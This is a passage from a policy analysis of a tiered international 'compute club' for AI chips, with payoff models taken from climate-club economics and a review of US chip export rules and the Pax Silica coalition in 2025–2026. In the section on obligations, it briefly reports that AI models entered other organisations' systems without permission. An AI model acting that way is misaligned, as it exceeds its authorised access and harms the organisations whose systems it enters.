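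Now let the club's chips be worth 20 to a member. A state outside gets a fraction q of that value from other suppliers. If q is 0 it gets nothing, and if q is 1 it does as well outside as in. The access premium is 20(1 − q). A member stays if the premium is at least as large as the 8 it would gain by ceasing to comply:

20(1 − q) ≥ 8, so q ≤ 0.6

| Outside supply, q | Access premium | Each of ten members gets | A single leaver gets | Result |
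|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 28 | All stay |
| 0.6 | 8 | 30 | 30 | All stay, but only just |
| 0.7 | 6 | 30 | 32 | Members leave |

A member gets 20 in safety and 20 in chips, less costs of 10, for a total of 30. A state that leaves keeps 18 of the safety benefit and replaces a fraction q of the chip benefit, where q is how useful a rival's chips are relative to the club's. At q = 0.5, a leaver gets 28, so states stay. If a modest improvement in the rival's chips raises q to 0.7, a leaver gets 32, and each remaining state has the same reason to leave. Once all ten have left, each gets 14, less than half of what it had as a member.

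In general, if a member's compliance costs it c and is worth b to each state, and the club's chips are worth V to a member, it stays while V(1 − q) ≥ c − b. Suppose the club made its rules twice as demanding, raising c to 20 and b to 4. With all ten states inside, each would get 40 instead of 30. But a leaver would now gain 16 by not complying, so the club would hold only while q was at most 0.2. Nordhaus's $100 carbon price fails for much the same reason.

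The example so far leaves out the race between AI developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two rival blocs, in which the side that defects first gains some advantage when the race restarts. If that advantage were worth 3, it would raise a state's payoff from leaving the club at q = 0.5 from 28 to 31, and the state would leave. According to the same paper, an agreement is more stable if it does more to prevent a catastrophe, because abandoning it is then more dangerous. If each state's compliance were worth 4 instead of 2, at the original cost of 10, a state that left would gain only 6 by not complying. Adding the 3 from the race gives 9, which is less than the premium of 10, so the state would stay.

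A designer whose club is failing at q = 0.7 can widen the premium by giving members more or outsiders less. Raising the value of members' chips from 20 to 24 while outsiders still get 14 brings the premium back to 10. So does keeping members at 20 and cutting the outside supply from 14 to 10. Either change keeps the club together, but members get 34 with the first and 30 with the second. Similarly, in the climate model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), rewards for members and sanctions on outsiders hold together coalitions of about the same size, but rewards leave countries better off in total, while sanctions cut emissions more.

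Before the club existed, the ten states may all have been able to buy these chips with no rules attached, in which case each got 20. A club of ten gives each of them 30. At q = 0.5, a club of four gives each member only 18, but a member that left would get 16, so all four would stay even though the club had made them worse off. Such a club is stable but not profitable, and its members' governments could fairly say that they had joined under pressure. With six or more members, every member is better off than before the club existed.

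### When states are unequal

Predictions based on the average q can be badly wrong. Suppose five of the ten states have a good alternative, with q = 0.7, and five have a poor one, with q = 0.3. The average is 0.5, and if every state had that value, all ten would stay. With the split values, the first five leave and free ride, getting 24 each, while the five remaining members get 20 each. A designer should therefore estimate q for each state separately, focusing on the states whose compliance matters most.

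In climate policy, the countries that most need to join tend to be the most reluctant. Grabisch and colleagues cite work showing that large coalitions of unequal countries hold only if they include many that contribute little. In Nordhaus's model, Canada joins in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff and the European Union in 83 percent, against 63 percent for China, 53 for India and 45 for South Africa. The reluctant regions mostly have economies that emit a lot of carbon for their size, which makes cutting emissions expensive. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) likewise finds that differences in climate damage and in the cost of carbon taxes make cooperation harder. This problem may be smaller for compute, since the states that most need monitoring are also, apart from China, the ones that depend most on the club's chips.

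The club could put states with good alternatives in a separate tier with lighter obligations, or it could pay them to stay. In the example, each of the five states with q = 0.7 needs 2 more to stay. Each of the other five would still be better off paying this, because it would have 28 left in a club of ten, compared with 24 if it left and 20 if the club shrank to five. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that such payments can enlarge an agreement, sometimes to include everyone, but only with some form of commitment, and states could easily doubt promises of chips or money.

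Nordhaus also distrusts such payments because members can keep renegotiating them. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two of them can change the division. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and the bargaining never settles. A club that negotiated each member's chip allocation separately would invite this kind of bargaining. A single rule for everyone in the same tier, such as the right to buy without a licence, gives members much less to bargain over.

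### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the climate club don't retaliate against its tariffs. In *Boon or Bane?*, Hagen and Schneider allow for retaliation and find that it does enough damage to break up a coalition below a certain size. In larger coalitions, tariffs hold the members together and help attract new ones. In a later study, Hagen and Schneider conclude that the club needs both Europe and the United States, and that even a growing club can lose substantially from disrupted trade.

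The ten-state club behaves in the same way. Suppose a rival power outside the club can do 12 units of harm in total and spreads it evenly over the members. It might restrict its exports of critical minerals to them, as China has done. At q = 0.5, each member prefers staying by a margin of 2, so all the members would stay in a club of ten, where each suffers 1.2, but leave a club of five, where each suffers 2.4. The smallest club that can withstand the retaliation has six members. A real rival would probably concentrate the harm on the member with the smallest margin, since it could break the club that way with less total harm.

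*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, non-members retaliate with the tariffs that serve them best, yet every country ends up in the club. This is partly because the model uses the highest carbon price at which every country will join, so how strict the club can be depends on the strength of its founders. If the European Union and the United States found it, the price can reach $53 a ton and world emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price can reach $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, about two-thirds of the reduction an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. If the European Union is the only founder, the club achieves about one-third of that ideal reduction.

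The two studies reach different conclusions about whether Europe could manage without the United States, but in both, success depends on the founders' weight. For chips, that means enough control over supply to keep q low and enough economic size to withstand retaliation from the excluded states. Taiwan and the Netherlands have a great deal of control over supply but little economic size.

### When states look ahead

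The usual test assumes that a state thinking of leaving expects all the others to stay. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) consider this unrealistic. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, they instead assume that countries work out who would leave next, and who after that. They find that much larger agreements can last, and that several can exist side by side.

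Their method starts from the smallest possible club and works upwards, and it changes the result for the invented club at q = 0.7. In a club of two, each member gets 14. If one left, the other would get only 12 alone and would leave too, which would give both 14 again. Neither gains by leaving, so the club is stable. In a club of three, each member gets 16, but one that left would get 18 because the other two would stay, so the club breaks up. In a club of four, each member gets 18. If one left, another would follow, and the first would still get 18 as an outsider to the remaining pair, so the club is stable. The pattern continues, with clubs stable only when they have an even number of members, so the club of ten is stable.

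This safety is fragile. At q = 0.8 the same reasoning gives clubs of three, six and nine, so one of the ten states leaves and gets 34 while the other nine stay and get 28 each, and every state would prefer to be the one that leaves. The sizes that hold in Vosooghi and colleagues' model are also scattered. In the version they can solve exactly, the sizes are Tribonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the three before it. No real government could predict other governments' exits so precisely. More plausibly, governments would vaguely fear that one departure might start others, and this would help the club as long as they believed it.

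At the opposite extreme, some economists assume that a single exit ends the whole agreement. A state that left at q = 0.7 would then get 14 instead of 30, so no state would leave. A club could try to write this into its rules, but if one state did leave, the other nine would each have to give up 14 to end a club that still worked, and they would probably decide not to.

A charge for leaving is more credible, because the remaining members lose nothing by collecting it. Grabisch and colleagues find in a worked example that a cost of exit can lead to a larger stable agreement. In the ten-state club, a charge of 2 raises the limit on q from 0.6 to 0.7 without requiring any foresight from the members. The charge could be a deposit on future chip purchases that a state forfeits if it leaves. But a government that expects its outside supply to improve would count the deposit as part of the price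 of joining, and might not join.

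## Choosing the tiers and what each owes and receives

A single set of terms works badly when member states are unequal. In the ten-state example, the five states with good outside suppliers left. Tiers let a club ask less of some states than of others. Core members would set the rules and vote on them, while associates would accept obligations and receive access but have no veto. The designer has to decide which states belong in each tier and how much less associates should owe and receive than core members.

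### What to sort states by

Kelley (2010), in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, argues that differences between members hamper cooperation more than the number of members does. States can differ in what they want, what they can do, and what they know and believe. A government that can't stop smugglers because it has no trained customs officers needs help, while one that tells its officers to look away needs a reason to behave differently. A crude sorting rule would put both in the same tier.

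| Criterion | What it rewards | How a state could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the supply chain | Power over who gets chips | Subsidise a minor plant and claim to be a supplier |
| Quality of export controls | Laws, licensing staff and customs checks | Copy a model law and leave the enforcement office empty |
| Safety regulation | Binding rules for AI developers | Pass strict rules that apply to no company in the country |
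| Diversion risk | Few chips reaching forbidden buyers | Stop looking for smugglers, so that recorded cases fall |
| Political alignment | A friendly foreign policy | Offer investment or military bases that have nothing to do with AI |

A state's position in the supply chain is the hardest of these criteria to fake, since very few states can build a chokepoint, but it has little to do with safety. The Netherlands, for example, controls the most advanced lithography machines but hosts none of the largest AI developers. The club needs such states in the core mainly because they could ruin it from outside by selling to everyone else.

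Safety regulation is closest to the club's purpose, but a state with no frontier developers can pass a strict law without giving anything up. A better test is whether the rules have ever made a company change or delay something. For most states that test doesn't apply yet, and the club can learn more from their export controls.

Records of diversion can make a state look better or worse than it is. The trade data pointing to $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia might reflect a lax government, or just a busy trading hub. Checking chips directly would be fairer, because a government couldn't improve its result by investigating less. If inspectors pick 200 chips at random from the 10,000 a state has received and find all 200 where the records place them, they can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1.5 percent of the total are missing.

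Political alignment is the easiest criterion to apply and probably the worst. It can change at the next election, and core members could demote a state over an unrelated dispute, such as one about steel tariffs. Suppliers will never ignore alignment, particularly when they decide who may hold model weights, but tiers based on it would give governments no reason to regulate AI.

### Tiers of goods and tiers of companies

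A club can also grade the chips instead of the buyers. COCOM did this with goods for the Communist states. In its early years it banned exports of the most sensitive items, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored a third group. A CIA paper describes its rules as several embargo lists with notes and special procedures. According to The IT Law Wiki, COCOM later divided its lists by subject into industrial goods, munitions and atomic energy. Members could also ask their partners to approve the sale of a listed item as an exception. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* tabulates these approvals, with a separate table for computers.

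Item lists offend fewer governments because the same limit applies to every buyer. Exporters can also check a chip by comparing its specifications with the list. But companies design around the limits. When the United States restricted chips for China in 2022, Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. And a limit on goods gives a government no reason to adopt safety rules, since nothing it does will change how a chip is classified. An item list is therefore most useful for identifying chips weak enough for the club to leave out of its rules.

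Tiers of companies would let an approved operator buy chips for its data centres in any country. This fits an industry in which five American companies own most of the compute, and inspectors would find one operator easier to check than a whole government. Smugglers would respond by using shell companies and subsidiaries. A bigger drawback is that a state could host an approved company's data centre without accepting any obligations. In the ten-state example, company approvals raise q, the share of the chips' value that a state can get without joining.

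The three kinds of tier can work together. A state's tier would set how much compute it may import, an item list would define which chips count towards that total, and company approvals would decide which companies may receive them. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 combined all three.

### A lower tier that matches the upper one

Economists have studied how much the core should ask of associates for climate policy. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) changes Nordhaus's climate club so that it can work with very few members. Countries first decide whether to join the top tier. Those that join set their own carbon price, then require all other countries to charge at least a fixed fraction of it, called the match rate. A country that charges less faces tariffs from the whole top tier.

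Top-tier members want the highest match rate they can impose without starting a trade war. Iverson assumes that this rate equals the top tier's share of world output, so a top tier made up of the United States and the European Union could demand about 43 percent. This assumption is rough, and Iverson also tries match rates as low as 29 percent for the same pair.

Matching makes the leaders themselves more ambitious. The efficient carbon price takes into account the harm that another ton of emissions does to the whole world, but a group of countries normally considers only the harm to itself. Suppose countries differ only in size, the top tier makes up a share s of the world, and the match rate is m. The price that suits the top tier best, as a fraction of the efficient price, is then

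s + m(1 − s)

The United States and the European Union account for about 22 percent of both emissions and climate damage. With no matching, they would choose 22 percent of the efficient price. With a match rate of 0.43, they would choose 0.22 + 0.43 × 0.78, or about 56 percent, because each rise in their own price now brings emissions cuts elsewhere that cost them nothing. Iverson's full model, which allows for differences in pollution and costs, gives 60 percent.

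| Arrangement | Carbon price in the US and EU, as a share of the efficient price | World emissions cuts, as a share of the efficient level |
|---|---|---|
| No club | 11% | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and EU | 22% | 9% |
| Tiered club led by the US and EU | 60% | 32% |

The ordinary club in this comparison never attracts a third member, so it looks worse than the clubs in Nordhaus's model. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's single-tier club, with China among its founders, achieves about twice as much as Iverson's tiered one. Tiers are a way to make some progress when countries can't reach a broad agreement as equals.

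In Iverson's main version, the top tier is stable only when it pairs the European Union with the United States, the United Kingdom, or Australia. The United States would be $3.6 billion a year better off if the European Union and the United Kingdom formed the top tier without it. But the world gains about $320 billion a year more when the United States takes part, so the others could easily compensate it. No top tier of three or more members is stable, because each new member shrinks the group whose matching makes membership worthwhile. China gains almost $70 billion a year in the lower tier but would lose $10 billion a year in the top tier, so a large state that refuses heavy obligations may still accept light ones.

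Light obligations can also achieve a lot for their cost, because a country's first emissions cuts are its cheapest. If countries with 22 percent of emissions do all the cutting, the cost is 11.3 times what it would be if every country did its efficient share. If the rest of the world adopts a carbon price 10 percent as high as theirs, the multiple falls to 2.5. The same is probably true of safety rules. Keeping a list of large data centres costs far less than testing every frontier model before release, so it makes sense to get these lists from a hundred states before asking a few for stricter tests.

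In Iverson's club, obligations are hardest to enforce on the two leaders, the United States and the European Union. Tariffs well below 1 percent would keep Britain and Canada to their obligations, and about 5 percent would be enough for Australia and Brazil. The European Union would have to threaten a tariff of more than 7 percent to hold the United States to the agreed price. If the two leaders never threaten each other, each sets its price in its own interest, and the world achieves 16 percent of the efficient cuts instead of 32 percent.

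The carbon design carries over only partly to AI safety. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts 43 percent as much does 43 percent as much good. An AI catastrophe, however, could come from the single most careless developer, which might be based in an associate state with lighter rules. Iverson considers it an attraction of the lower tier that its industries pay the lowest carbon prices in the world, but lighter obligations in a compute club would lead companies to move frontier training to the states with the weakest rules. The club should therefore apply identical rules to the largest training runs in every tier and give associates lighter duties for everything else.

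### States that pay but don't join

Some states may be willing to help the club without accepting its rules. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) adds such a role to the standard model of an environmental agreement. A *supporter* stays outside the agreement but pays its members, which makes membership attractive to at least one other outsider.

In a worked example with 50 identical countries, only three form a stable agreement without payments. If a fourth joined, its payoff would fall from 55.5 to 54, so it stays out. One supporter can change this by paying 6, split equally among the four members.

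| | Agreement of three, no supporter | Agreement of four, one supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Each member gets | 51.5 | 54 + 1.5 = 55.5 |
| The supporter gets | – | 61.5 − 6 = 55.5 |
| Each free rider gets | 55.5 (47 countries) | 61.5 (45 countries) |

The supporter pays 6 and gains 6 from the larger agreement, so it breaks even, as does the country that joins. The three original members gain 4 each and the free riders 6 each. Nobody loses, but every outsider would prefer another country to be the supporter. The published version, *International environmental agreements with support* (Ansink, Weikard and Withagen, 2019), reports higher payoffs for members, supporters and free riders under fairly mild conditions.

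The model relies on the new member keeping its promise after it is paid. Ansink and Withagen suggest that a third-party fund could hold the payments until countries meet their targets. A compute club could do much the same by spending a supporter's money on chips and delivering them in instalments.

Some countries support peacekeeping by helping to pay for troops that others send. In a compute club, a rich state with few data centres might play a similar supporting role by financing inspectors or a shared laboratory for testing models. This role should be closed to any state that hosts a lot of compute, because such a state could use it to buy its way out of inspection.

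### Two tiers in the ten-state club

In the ten-state club, a core member pays 10 to comply, makes every state safer by 2, and receives chips worth 20. Now add an associate tier whose members do half as much: each pays 5 and makes every state safer by 1. If associates receive chips worth A, an associate gets A − 5 from membership plus the 1 it contributes to its own safety. Outside, it would get 20q from other suppliers. It therefore stays while

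A − 4 ≥ 20q

| Tier | Value of chips received | Stays while q is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 20 | 0.6 |
| Associate | 20 | 0.8 |
| Associate | 16 | 0.6 |
| Associate | 12 | 0.4 |
| Associate | 10 | 0.3 |

Associates with full access are harder to lure away than core members. If their access is worth 12, they are much easier to lure away, and they all leave if the rival's chips improve until q is 0.5 for everyone, while the core stays. Giving associates half the access for half the obligations produces the least stable tier in the table, even though it sounds fair, because the rival supplier offers them the same chips as core members. Associates with half the obligations need four-fifths of the access to be as stable as the core.

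A generous associate tier can keep the divided club together, in which five states have a good alternative (q = 0.7) and five a poor one (q = 0.3). If the states with good alternatives become associates with full access, they stay and get 30 each instead of 24, while the five core members get 25 each instead of 20. Paying the states with good alternatives to accept full obligations would raise these payoffs to 32 and 28, but only if those states believed the promise of payment.

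Core members would now rather be associates. One that moved down would save 5 in costs, lose 1 in safety and keep all its chips, for a total of 29 instead of 25. Rationing chips would prevent this only if the club cut associates' access to 16, and at that level the states with q = 0.7 leave again. If states can choose their own tier, chips alone can't keep both the core members in the core and the q = 0.7 states in the club.

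The club can fix this either by assigning tiers according to something a state can't easily change, such as how much compute its territory holds, or by giving core members a benefit other than chips that is worth at least 4. The obvious choice is a vote on the rules. Governments that care about the rules may value a vote that highly, and those that don't are better suited to the associate tier.

### Obligations the club could grade

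Safety has no equivalent of the carbon price, so the designer has to divide a list of separate duties among the tiers. The division below is one possibility.

| Obligation | Core tier | Associate tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owner and location of every advanced chip, open to inspectors | The same for data centres above an agreed size |
| Reports of large training runs | Before each run starts, with a safety plan | Identical |
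| Outside audits | Of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and of security | Of security; of models too if the state hosts a frontier developer |
| Incident reports | All significant failures, shared with the whole core | Serious failures only, with warnings from the core in return |

The United States would have to belong to the core of any such club, but it would currently fail most of the core's requirements. Its main recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

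As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
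3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

These requirements would be useful if they were binding, but the accord creates no new regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague mention of possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

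Of the measures listed above, the accord partly provides for outside audits. None of its four layers includes a chip register or requires a company to tell the government about a training run. A register would in any case need Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to take part, since they are three of the five largest owners of AI compute, and none of them signed. Some companies have voluntarily disclosed incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have reported incidents from their own testing. But a club could hardly count on voluntary disclosure continuing after an incident bad enough to drive away a company's customers.

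The American government has also moved away from compulsory reporting. A 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped it on returning to office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A newer framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary and confidential, so other states can't read it and match its standard. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

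If associates owed a fixed fraction of what core members owe, as in Iverson's club, their obligations would currently be a fraction of commitments that are only voluntary. The United States would have to require at least the audits and incident reports by law before it could credibly ask other governments for anything similar.

### The objection that tiers entrench hierarchy

Other states would write the rules that associates follow and control the chips they receive in return. Iverson expects critics to dismiss the climate version as "neocolonial bullying", in which rich countries force poorer ones to help with a problem the rich mostly caused. Iverson replies that no climate agreement will work without some coercion, and that the largest economies are best placed to apply it and may even have a duty to. The lower tier also benefits, because its members suffer much less climate damage while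 paying a lower carbon price than the leaders. Every country in the model ends up better off than with no agreement.

This is a fair answer for a country that accepts the estimates of climate damage. Estimates of the danger from AI are much more disputed, and a government that doubts them will see mainly the burdens of membership. In the ten-state example, a government that could already buy the chips freely and saw no value in the extra safety would consider itself 5 worse off as an associate, even with full access.

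States that do value safety can lose as well. Suppose only two of the ten states are in the core and the other eight are associates with access worth 12. Each core member gets 22 and each associate 19, compared with 20 before the club for a state that could buy chips freely. If q is 0.3, an associate that left would get only 17, so all eight stay even though the club has made them worse off and the core better off. Iverson's conclusion that everyone gains depends on the numbers in the climate model, in which the top tier demands as much as other countries will accept, regardless of fairness.

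The match rate offers associates some protection, which Iverson's reply doesn't mention. If their obligations are a fixed fraction of what the core actually does, the core can't increase their burden without increasing its own. Associates would also have a good reason to ask for evidence of the core's compliance, since that compliance would determine how much they owed. But matching protects associates only from having to do more. The core could still vote, without them, to reduce the chips they receive.

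## Country tiers for AI chips tried by the United States in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States wrote three sets of rules that sorted foreign buyers of AI chips, and founded a coalition that offered its members closer access to American technology. It never enforced the first set and withdrew the second while it was still a draft. The third took effect on 19 November 2026. These schemes are the closest thing so far to a trial of country tiers for chips, although none of them required a government to regulate its AI developers.

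### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule extended American licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions based on where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No national cap |
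| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | A cap of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | Almost none |

American export rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance*, its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million for the whole period, or about 50,000 H100s.

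Small orders didn't count towards the cap. Any one buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for a university or a hospital group. Large companies could also avoid the cap by getting one of two kinds of approval from the US government. One kind, open to companies based in the first tier, let them build data centres throughout the second tier. An approved company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute at home. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 250,000 of them across the second tier, including up to 70,000 in Poland, which was more than Poland's national cap.

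A company based in a second-tier country could apply for approval in one country at a time. Each approval would have let it import about 320,000 H100s into that country by the end of 2027.

In return, approved companies had to protect their data centres to the standard the US government requires of cloud providers holding its most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to guard the sites, vet their staff and report regularly on where their chips were. Separately, the rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models.

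The rule rewarded companies much more than governments. A government that signed an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double its country's cap to 100,000 H100s, while a single approved company in the same country could import more than three times that number. The best terms were therefore for building secure data centres, which companies can do by themselves. A compute club would need to give governments the larger reward, because only they can pass safety laws and send inspectors.

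### Objections to the tiers

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier. They included Poland, a NATO member, which protested. Ireland, which isn't in NATO, was in the first tier. The division would also have been hard to enforce, because a buyer in Germany can send a server to Warsaw without passing through customs. A club that puts members of a single market in different tiers would have to introduce controls on chip shipments between them.

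Other governments objected to the ranking itself. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to the idea that the United States had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier. Washington was courting all three as partners in other fields at the time. A general ranking of countries is likely to offend governments in this way, because a close ally in one respect finds itself ranked as second-rate in another.

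Microsoft and Nvidia warned that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. It was reasonable to expect that their governments would want to, but China had few chips to sell them. Huawei's entire output for 2026, estimated at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, would fill the caps of fewer than 18 countries, and Chinese companies want most of those chips themselves. In the short run, the caps were more likely to cause resentment and a stronger wish to find other suppliers later.

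The rule also had defenders, including analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in May 2025. The best argument for it is that most countries would probably never have reached the cap, because few outside the United States and China buy much AI compute, and the exceptions for small orders and approved companies were generous. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which already needed licences under older rules, might even have been better off with a published quota than waiting for Washington to judge each shipment.

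This argument would have weakened every year, because the caps were fixed while the market was growing several-fold. Fifty thousand H100s is about 0.2 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. One large data centre would have used up a country's ordinary quota.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies as background to that decision. Nobody therefore knows whether governments would have tightened their export controls to earn a higher cap, or whether companies would have paid for extra security. The episode is evidence only about how states react when they learn their tier.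 States in the second tier had no say in their placement and objected to it during the four months they had to do so.

### The draft of March 2026

The administration promised a replacement, and in March 2026 press reports described a draft that sorted buyers mainly by how many chips they wanted. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would reportedly have needed only a simple review. Larger clusters would have needed advance approval. A company that wanted more than about 200,000 chips in one country would have had to involve the host government, which would have been expected to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

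Sorting by volume has several advantages for a compute club. No country has reason to feel insulted, since buyers in Warsaw and Madrid face the same thresholds. Volume is also a better guide to danger than a list of allies, because training a frontier model takes a very large cluster in any country. And the host government gets involved when a company wants something very valuable, which is the best time to ask that government for safety laws and inspections. The draft would apparently have asked for investment at that point.

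Buyers can stay under the threshold by splitting their orders. Twenty companies with a common owner could each order 1,000 chips and together receive 20,000 after only simple reviews. Any threshold of this kind needs a check on who owns the buyer and a rule for adding up the chips at sites that work together.

### Pax Silica

While the administration had no rule for chips, the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration on 12 December. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate AI Opportunity Statement about spreading the use of AI.

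The coalition's founders seem to have chosen members for what they could contribute. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Australia brings minerals, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar bring energy and capital, and Singapore is a data network hub and the regional base of many American technology companies. The Netherlands, whose lithography machines make it one of the most important states in the supply chain, stayed out at first despite repeated American approaches. It signed at a summit in June 2026, along with Germany and Argentina, as IANS (2026) reports in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*.

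Signing the Pax Silica Declaration commits a state to very little. The Australian Government's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the full text, which states what the signatories recognise, believe, encourage and intend. They intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, protecting sensitive technology and responding to unfair trade practices. The declaration contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, described it as non-binding when it announced that Singapore had signed.

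The only passage about access is a promise that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner, reserve any chips or mention export licences, so a state that needed a licence before signing still needs one. The Atlantic Council expects signatories to get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. But their own companies appear ineligible to take part in the American government's programme for exporting complete AI systems, which makes the offer less attractive.

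One Pax Silica project, Pax Pass, could eventually give members a more definite benefit. It is a planned platform for moving valuable AI goods through customs, starting in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed up those that qualify, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Bean points out in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the platform's tracking data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. Faster customs clearance in return for traceable chips would be a small version of the exchange that a compute club needs. But Pax Pass's second phase is meant to include Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica when Bean wrote, so this benefit may not be reserved for members either.

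The European Union signed the declaration on 25 June 2026, half a year after the launch. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", a goal for which the Commission had just adopted a package of measures. That goal may help explain the delay, because Europe wants to depend less on foreign technology and the coalition helps its members buy American products. The declaration is not binding, so the Commission could sign it without giving up the goal.

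Pax Silica's purpose is security of supply. Its declaration doesn't use the word "safety" and mentions only that "trustworthy systems" matter for security and prosperity. IANS reported that the American official in charge used the June summit to promote AI policies that favour growth over restriction. A government could sign every agreement offered and still let its developers train and release any model.

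Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months, which fits the economic models in which an agreement can be large if it asks little of its members. Bean lists the usual criticisms, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

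An inner group has since begun to form. On 15 November 2026, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration and agreed to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the coalition's seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten have adopted shared definitions of what needs protecting and plan five working groups, including one on technology security.

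Countries need common definitions before they can adopt common controls, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no trade restrictions or treaty obligations. The group also lacks the Netherlands and Taiwan, so its members alone could not yet decide where most advanced chips and chipmaking machines go.

### The rule of November 2026

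The rule now in force came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced two controls. One applies to five countries and the other to remote use of chips anywhere in the world.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which the Bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older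 licence requirements for three existing groups of countries. Together these provisions create a new set of tiers, although the Bureau doesn't use that term.

| Buyer's location | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including American allies in Europe and East Asia | None |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, except for American-owned companies |
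| Countries on older American lists concerned with national security and missiles | Required |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Required, with limits on remote use abroad by their companies |

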